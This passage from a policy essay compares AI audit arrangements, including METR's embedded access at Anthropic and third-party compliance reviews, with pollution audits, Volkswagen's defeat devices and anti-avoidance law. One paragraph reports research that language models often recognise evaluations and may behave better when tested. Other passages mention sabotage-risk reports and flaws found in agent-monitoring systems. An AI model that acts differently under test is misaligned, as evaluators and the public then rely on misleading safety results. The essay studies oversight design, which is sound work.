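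Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems during the experiment reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform is unlikely to have worked only by attracting more honest people.

The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The more honest reports were useful because the regulator could act on them.

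The Gujarat experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment without back-checks might have produced lazy audits instead of dishonest ones. The auditors also took measurements that a second person with the right instrument could repeat, whereas no such instrument exists for judging whether an AI developer's safeguards are "adequate". Some parts of an AI audit would be easier to back-check. For example, a checker could repeat a sample of the developer's tests on the same model and compare the scores.

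### Volkswagen and the predictable test

An honest auditor can measure accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory emissions test required for sale in the United States, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

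Volkswagen wrote software that used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was in a laboratory. The software turned the emission controls fully on there and weakened them on the road. The company admitted this in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

US law banned these "defeat devices", so Volkswagen broke the rules. But an auditor who checked the paperwork would have found a valid certificate and a laboratory test carried out correctly. The road test exposed the fraud because the software did not detect that the car was being tested. The BMW's results also showed that a diesel car could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

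An AI model may recognise a test even if nobody designed it to. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass even if its developer did not cheat.

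Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by drawing them from records of real use and keeping the exact material from the developer until they have finished. This conflicts to some extent with making tests repeatable. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A fixed test lets a second auditor check the first one's work, but developers can also train for it. One compromise is to publish the method and draw a fresh sample of questions for every audit.

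### Reviews of developers' safety frameworks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes voluntary reviews in which outsiders check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. A company can choose from three levels of ambition for its review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
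| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Operational records and technical systems as well |
| Published result | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
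| If the company has not complied | No delay to its plans | Some activities wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some activities wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company wants one | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A developer that chose the minimalist version could announce that one of the world's largest accounting firms had reviewed its safety framework, even if the firm had read only public documents and organisation charts. The public would not learn the firm's conclusions. Such a review would be useful practice for a company new to them, but it would be close to symbolic compliance if presented as assurance to the public.

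Even a comprehensive compliance review checks only whether the company followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an "adequacy review", which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. In the example of the 500 dangerous requests, comprehensive compliance reviewers would examine the logs, the software and the staff's account of the test, and could still correctly conclude that the developer had complied. The distinction matters in practice because an accounting firm can check whether a test took place but may be unable to judge whether it was the right test.

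Compliance reviews can still uncover a good deal. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't mentioned to senior managers. Other staff may say less when a reviewer is listening. A review would also have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI made the loss-of-control assessment for GPT-6 Astra that its legal framework describes.

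### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams use. According to a Ukrainian report on the announcement (Sizov, 2026), METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it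 does not reveal the redacted content.

METR published the first results three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, and it held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

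The researchers wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A compliance audit might have confirmed that Anthropic published the report on time and covered the required topics. METR instead used internal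 data to question a judgement in the report, which comes much closer to testing whether the policy serves its purpose.

Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

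METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" for this assessment. That is much broader than the categories in Anthropic's October announcement. Work on the assessment began two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. METR's next assessments will show which terms apply in practice.

The redactions were also much heavier than in March 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In that earlier review, METR examined each of five redactions and concluded that revealing the text would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

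### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

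The last criticism is the most serious. Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can send METR's researchers home, and a bank cannot do that to its examiners. METR can warn the public but cannot order changes as a regulator can. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

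In a September post, Gyges goes further and writes that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's November reports count against that suspicion, because METR disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. A company that wanted only a friendly endorsement would have gained little from either. But one disagreement does not show how METR would behave if it risked losing access over a harsher finding.

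### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They must also form internal safety teams by then. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September.

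The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could meet the hiring deadline by paying a consulting firm to confirm that its new safety team exists. The original pledge also gives companies a choice, since Anthropic describes it as a promise to partner with independent "auditors or evaluators". Whether companies meet the hiring deadline will be easy to verify, but it matters less than whether the auditors can examine unreleased models and publish what they find.

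Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The engrossed bill guarantees auditors access to unredacted documents and limits their financial ties to developers, which improves on a review that a company can cancel. But it doesn't assign auditors at random or pay them from a central fund, as was done in Gujarat, so auditors still risk losing a client. And because the auditor judges compliance with the developer's own framework, an audit should be easier to pass if that framework is vague.

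The arrangements that have already produced results compare as follows.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | What the auditor tests | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | Often depends on the software vendor | Selection rates by sex and race | A summary, if the employer considers itself covered |
| DSA | The platform | The platform | A legal right to data and premises | Each duty, including whether measures against risks are effective | A public report with redactions |
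| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random assignment | A central fund | Measurements at the factory | Pollution against a legal limit | A report to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR, apart from free use of the models | Close to that of staff, while Anthropic allows it | Anthropic's conclusions about risk | METR's public report, after Anthropic's redactions |

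METR has the best access and asks the most useful question, but it has the weakest legal position. SB 315 will give auditors a stronger legal position but a narrower question to answer. Of these arrangements, only Gujarat's reform has experimental evidence that it changed what auditors reported and what companies did.

### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Companies have good reason to worry about giving outside reviewers access, because a reviewer may see security weaknesses or research methods that a competitor would pay for. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties were the source of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend controlled reading rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and background checks like those for employees.

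Outsiders can also improve security. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold evidence from the public than from an auditor. A developer could send the full report to a state official and publish a redacted version. The official could then judge whether the redactions hid trade secrets or unfavorable findings, which readers of METR's November report cannot do.

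Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. METR's work on research acceleration took about 27 weeks of one person's time, which is tiny compared with the effort of building a frontier model. Staff interviews, legal checks and data preparation add to the cost. Homewood and colleagues warn that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so even a modest review may be too expensive for a small developer.

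Automation can make audits cheaper but may also narrow them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm built to run the tests that Local Law 144 requires. They also list problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data, which faster calculation does not fix.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published a template for safety frameworks and contributed to the proposal for compliance reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This experience makes METR an obvious choice of auditor, but it would sometimes have to judge developers against practices it helped design.

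A joint team of accountants and AI specialists could divide the work. The accountants, whose firms have more staff and long experience of checking records, would establish whether the developer followed its procedures, and the AI specialists would test whether the safeguards held. In Gujarat, staff from local engineering colleges could re-measure a factory's pollution, but checking METR's conclusions in the same way would require a second expert team with similar access. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so it could let one of them repeat a sample of METR's work.

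## How to write requirements that are harder to defeat

Even a skilled and independent auditor may have to give a developer a clean report if the duty is easy to satisfy on paper. Lawmakers can make that less likely in how they word the duty. They can write a bright-line rule, such as "report within 15 days", or a standard, such as "report promptly". A company can exploit the rule by reporting in the last hour of the fifteenth day, and the standard by arguing that six weeks was prompt.

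### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas companies have to predict what a standard requires, and a court or regulator settles it afterwards. A rule therefore tends to cost more to write, while a standard costs more each time someone applies it.

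Suppose a rule on model releases costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each release, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. The totals are equal at ten releases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. If AI changes so quickly that lawmakers have to write the rule twice, the standard stays cheaper up to 21 releases. On this reasoning, rules suit deadlines, which come up often and don't go out of date. A standard suits the choice of safety tests, because developers release few frontier models and tests go out of date quickly.

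Rules can also cover too much or too little. A threshold based on training computation, for example, can miss a dangerous distilled model. Standards have a different weakness in AI, where developers know more than officials about what good precautions cost. A developer can therefore exaggerate the cost and argue that doing very little was reasonable.

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, is more concerned with certainty. Slaw's *Standards, Rules, and Law's Quest for Certainty* (2021) quotes his view that rules work better than standards when the conduct is "simple, stable (not changing unpredictably across time)" and doesn't involve huge economic interests. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. In such a field, advisers can plan around each precise rule, and lawmakers respond with more rules until nobody can predict how they fit together.

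For such fields, Braithwaite proposes in *Making tax law more certain* (2003) that the legislature enact a few binding principles, including one against avoidance, and add detailed rules to help people apply them. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence. If the principle was that all pay is subject to the charge, an employer could not avoid it by paying bonuses in fine wine, even if wine was missing from the list of taxable commodities.

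*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) used data on nursing homes to show that regulators do not necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague standards. Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, while American inspectors had hundreds of more specific ones. Nobody can check hundreds of rules in one visit, so two inspectors may check different ones in the same home. Making each rule more precise can therefore make the whole inspection less consistent. But officials may find it much harder to agree on whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate than on whether a nursing home is clean, which inspectors can see for themselves.

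*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) uses an example from securities dealing to show the trade-off between precise rules and broad principles. A regulator might require a firm to carry out every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The firm could avoid the deadline by combining small orders until they passed the limit, and some customers might do better if the firm took longer. A principle that the firm must treat its customers fairly is harder to sidestep, but the firm may not know what the regulator considers fair. A long rule with definitions and exceptions gives more guidance but leaves more gaps.

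Principles also let a regulator act against conduct that nobody foresaw. Traders at Citigroup in London once sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting several markets. They broke no specific rule, but the UK's Financial Services Authority fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for breaching two broad principles on care and risk management.

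Black identifies seven paradoxes of regulation by principles, and several could arise with AI. Principles are supposed to give firms flexibility, but firms that fear punishment may copy one another or treat informal guidance as binding. Consultants add to this by selling firms similar systems. A regulator has to enforce a principle to make it credible, but if it punishes every mistake, firms will demand precise rules. A firm that has to guess what the regulator will accept may also ask "are we likely to be able to get away with it?" and treat a breach as a business risk.

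Black proposes combining principles with detailed rules, so that the principles cover gaps in the rules and the rules make the principles clearer. She wrote in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010) that the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but that detailed rules did little better. Cunningham argues in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"* (2007) that neither label fairly describes a complex regulatory system. Lawmakers still have to decide which parts of a duty to make precise.

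### What accountants and tax advisers do with each

In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how a company should report a lease. The aggressive choice kept the lease off the balance sheet, which made the company's debts look smaller. Officers applying a less precise standard agreed with one another more, and were less likely to make the aggressive choice, than officers applying a more precise one. Under the more precise standard, a strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made aggressive reporting less likely.

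*The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) describes two experiments with tax practitioners, who applied a standard for how much support a tax position needed before a client could take it without special disclosure. One version of the standard used vague words, which the practitioners read generously. When a stricter numerical threshold replaced those words, practitioners could no longer stretch the wording, so they judged the evidence for the client's position more generously instead. Their decisions were about as aggressive under the number as under the words.

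If a developer's safety framework sets a capability threshold at 50 percent on a hacking test, staff can't argue about what counts as "meaningful" assistance with hacking. But if a model scores 55 percent, they can still argue that some questions had leaked into its training data and that its real score is lower.

The two sets of experiments found different effects of vague standards, which made financial officers more cautious but gave tax practitioners room to be aggressive. This may be because a financial officer signs accounts that a regulator or court may later question, while a tax adviser works for a client who wants to pay less tax. In the tax experiments, the numerical threshold was stricter as well as more precise, so they can't isolate the effect of precision.

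Other research supports the incentive explanation. In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked experienced auditors whether they would let a client use an aggressive accounting method. When the auditors had a reason to please the client, they allowed the method and interpreted the accounting standards in a way that justified it. A later experiment, *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, found that people with short-term incentives reported more income under precise standards than under less precise ones, while people with long-term incentives reported less.

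Data from real companies are mixed too. *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (2016) reports that managers on average used the discretion in principles-based standards to describe transactions better. But some used it to manage earnings, especially when the company was near bankruptcy, growing fast or issuing shares. An AI developer that needs to raise money or match a rival's launch has similar reasons to misuse any discretion that safety rules give it.

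None of this research involved AI developers, and the experiments used hypothetical cases. The research gives lawmakers little reason to think that precise wording alone will make developers careful. A vague duty seems most likely to work when the person applying it expects someone competent to question the result.

### Clauses against avoidance

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in their tax law, which lets the authorities cancel a scheme's tax benefit even if the scheme meets the wording of a specific provision. The UK's rule, adopted in 2013, applies to tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant law. Officials consider whether the result fits the policy behind that law and whether the scheme involves contrived steps. The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers, because the rule doesn't apply if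 a reasonable person could think the scheme reasonable.

Before using the general rule, British tax officials have to consult an independent panel. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion. The gold served the same purpose as the fine wine in earlier schemes, but officials could use the general rule against it without needing a new provision.

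Canada's rule has had a more contested record. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada decided a case about a company with about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions. Canadian law restricts the use of old losses once someone acquires control of a company. An investor stayed below the legal threshold for control but used a contract to gain much the same power, as British companies had done with orphan subsidiaries. The court ruled seven to one that this abused the restriction. But the ruling came 15 years after the deal began, and the court had sided with taxpayers in important cases in 2005 and 2021.

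The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar clause for the largest platforms. Article 13 forbids "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with their main duties, whether the behaviour is contractual, commercial or technical. It mentions interface design and also bars companies from splitting up their services to stay under the Act's size thresholds. Regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to evade its duties. However, the clause has little enforcement record. The Commission's first two fines under the Act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, were for breaches of specific duties, not of Article 13.

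The Digital Services Act bans designs that deceive or manipulate users, or that "materially distort" or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission relied on this ban when it fined X over its paid verification badge. The ban does not apply to practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, so it adds little against manipulative cookie banners.

Courts can also defeat avoidance without a special clause by reading a provision in light of its purpose. In 2004 UBS and Deutsche Bank paid bonuses in shares of specially created companies. A tax exemption covered shares that an employee might have to give up under certain conditions, so the banks attached such conditions to the shares. One of UBS's conditions depended on the level of the London stock market over a short period. It took until 2016 for the UK Supreme Court to rule against the banks,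 on the ground that the exemption covered only shares whose conditions had a genuine business purpose.

A frontier model may be out of date within months, so a ruling after 12 or 15 years would not help the people exposed to the model, though it might still deter other developers. American judges also vary in how far they will go beyond a statute's words, so SB 53's instruction to construe the Act liberally is useful but uncertain protection. An anti-avoidance clause for AI would work better with a regulator that can give a quick provisional answer before a release.

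### One duty in three drafts

Consider a duty with simple wording: "Before deploying a frontier model, publish a summary of its risk assessment." SB 53's transparency report, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes, is a more detailed version of this duty. A developer could try four moves against the simple version:

- It calls the release a preview and says that it has not deployed the model yet.
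- It uses the model only inside the company, where the model may still write software, run experiments and reach other systems.
- It publishes generic text, such as "we assessed the relevant risks and found them acceptable".
- It assesses the model under a different framework from the one it announced, so readers can't match the results to its promises.

A bright-line version might read: "At least 14 days before more than 1,000 people outside the developer can use a frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment that includes the results of at least ten safety tests." A developer could not avoid this rule by calling a release to more than 1,000 outside users a "preview". But the rule doesn't cover internal use, and a developer can satisfy it with ten easy tests or with tests from any framework it likes.

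A standard might read: "In good time before a frontier model creates significant new risks, the developer must give the public a fair and adequate summary of its assessment of those risks." This wording could cover a preview release, and perhaps internal use. A generic summary would probably not be "adequate". But the developer is the first to decide whether a risk is significant and new, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove that it was, perhaps long after the release.

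A combined version would need more text:

1. **Purpose.** This duty exists so that people outside the developer can judge a model's severe risks, and the evidence about them, before those risks arise. Officials and courts must apply every other clause in a way that serves this purpose.
2. **Triggers.** The duty applies before more than 1,000 people outside the developer can use the model. It also applies before the developer lets the model run code on internal systems without a person approving each action. Labelling, dividing or timing a release does not avoid a trigger if people face the same risk.
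3. **Content.** For each risk in the developer's published framework, the summary must give the threshold, the tests, the results, the main reasons the results could be wrong and the developer's conclusion.
4. **Internal use.** If only the internal trigger applies, the developer must send the summary to the state first and publish it within 60 days, with any redactions explained.
5. **Departures.** A developer that omits an item or uses a different method must say so in the summary, give its reasons and show how readers can get equivalent information.

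The second clause would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro within days of its launch, when Google opened the "experimental" model to free users. The fifth clause would have required OpenAI to explain why it assessed GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework instead of the tiers in its legal document. OpenAI could have done that easily for cybersecurity, where the two documents nearly match. For loss of control, it would have had to identify an equivalent assessment or admit it had none.

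| Move | Bright-line version | Standard | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the release a preview | Stops it above 1,000 users | Probably stops it, after a dispute about "significant" risk | Stops it above 1,000 users, and makes it harder to split a launch into smaller groups |
| Using the model only internally | Does not stop it | Stops it only if a regulator learns of the use and shows that the risk is significant | Stops it once the model runs code without approval |
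| Publishing generic text | Partly stops it, but the developer can choose easy tests | Stops it if a regulator can judge what is adequate | Mostly stops it, although the tests may still be poor |
| Assessing under a different framework | Does not stop it | Allows it if the summary is informative | Allows it if the developer explains the change and covers the same risks |
| Main costs | Delays harmless releases, and lawmakers must update the numbers | More disputes, less advance notice and a need for expert officials | More paperwork, possible exposure of sensitive details and some uncertainty about the purpose clause |

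A developer could still try to get round the combined version. It might have an employee click "approve" on every action without reading it, much like the lender with a human "veneer". The purpose clause would let a regulator object, since a person who reads nothing does not reduce the risk. Small updates to an existing model would need a separate trigger. A developer could also write its framework so vaguely that the third clause requires little.

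The duty to explain departures could also turn into a formality. Britain's corporate governance code lets companies comply with its provisions or explain why they have not, and the regulator has repeatedly criticised companies for boilerplate explanations. The fifth clause therefore requires equivalent information as well as a reason, so it would not be enough for a developer to write, "We used a method better suited to this model."

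### How detailed a framework should be

The combined version depends on the developer's own framework, and SB 53 leaves most of its content to the developer. Late amendments also simplified the bill's disclosure requirements, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law by Scott Singer and colleagues, treats how detailed frameworks are as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models, which matters here because officials can't use a detailed framework if nobody can check it.

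The amount of detail in a requirement should depend on how well people understand the subject. If a law fixed the exact tests, developers could train models to pass them, and a company that found a better test would have to break the law to use it.

Companies already know how to name the executive who approves a release, give dates for assessments and record disagreements, so the state could demand precise commitments on all three now. SaferAI's governance scores suggest there is room to do so. The science is weaker for estimating how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, and no one has found the right test for the law to prescribe. There the state could require a developer to name its current tests, say what result would change its decision and explain any later change. Outsiders could then compare the developer's conduct with its plan.

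California may soon revisit these choices. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 requires frameworks to address national and international standards, so the state could get more detail as those standards improve, without writing every test into law.

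### Objections

Critics of vague duties argue that a company should know what the law forbids before the state punishes it. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside findings against two television networks on this ground, because regulators had not given them fair notice that brief swearing or nudity could break the rules. A developer could make the same argument if California fined it under a purpose clause for a release that met every specific requirement.

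Precise wording does not remove this risk. Black argues that beyond a certain point, more precision makes a rule less certain, because extra conditions create gaps and contradictions. A rule is predictable when firms, regulators and courts understand it in the same way. The state could build that understanding by publishing examples, answering questions before a release and applying a new interpretation only to later conduct. It could also require proof of fault before imposing a penalty, as the Financial Services Authority did for breaches of its principles. In the combined draft, a developer can tell from the numbers and listed items what it has to do in most cases, so the purpose clause matters mainly when the developer has tried to get round them.

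Vague duties may also favour companies with large legal departments. A company with fifty lawyers can study every official speech for hints, while a small one has to guess or hire a consultant. When the UK regulator told financial firms to treat customers fairly, some observers described an "arms race" in costly compliance models. Detailed rules also favour rich companies, which can pay someone to find the gaps, as McBarnet's account of creative compliance shows. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers, which limits the problem for now.

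Smaller developers could benefit from a safe harbour, a set of steps that the state accepts as enough to comply. A UK government review found that regulators often combine goals with non-binding guidance and safe harbours, although few researchers have compared goals and rules systematically. Like any bright-line rule, a safe harbour lets companies take the listed steps and ignore a danger they know about. The state could withdraw the protection from a developer that knew the steps would not work for its model.

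The need for capable regulators is a harder problem. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) finds, using a mathematical model, that principles produce more relevant information than rules but are harder to enforce. Low penalties, such as SB 53's $1 million cap, therefore weaken the case for principles. SB 53 also has no systematic way to verify compliance, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. If the state can't check what a developer did, a vague duty may protect the public less than a simple deadline.

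States also compete with the companies for expert staff. After working on the Carnegie report, one writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Lawmakers could start with duties that existing officials can enforce, such as dates and required contents, and give regulators more discretion as they gain staff. Independent auditors could do some of the technical work, as long as developers could not choose the most lenient one.

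A duty to explain departures may also punish honest companies. For example, OpenAI's admissions about GPT-5.3-Codex gave critics much of their evidence against the company. Karnofsky also worries that strict promises pressure staff to understate danger.

The state can set penalties so that developers lose less by disclosing a departure from a requirement than by hiding it. Suppose it discovers 30 percent of hidden departures and fines each one $1 million. Hiding a departure then costs a developer $300,000 on average, before any damage to its reputation. If the state fined disclosed departures $500,000 each, a developer that cared only about money would hide them. If it charged $100,000, or nothing for a departure with a sound explanation, the developer would do better to disclose.

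Lighter penalties for disclosure should not give a developer permission to release a dangerous model. A company could explain clearly and accurately that it had skipped an important safeguard to save time, which would inform the public without making it safer. The state would need a separate power to delay the release or require the safeguard, which SB 53 does not provide. It could then reduce the company's penalty for being honest and still stop the release.
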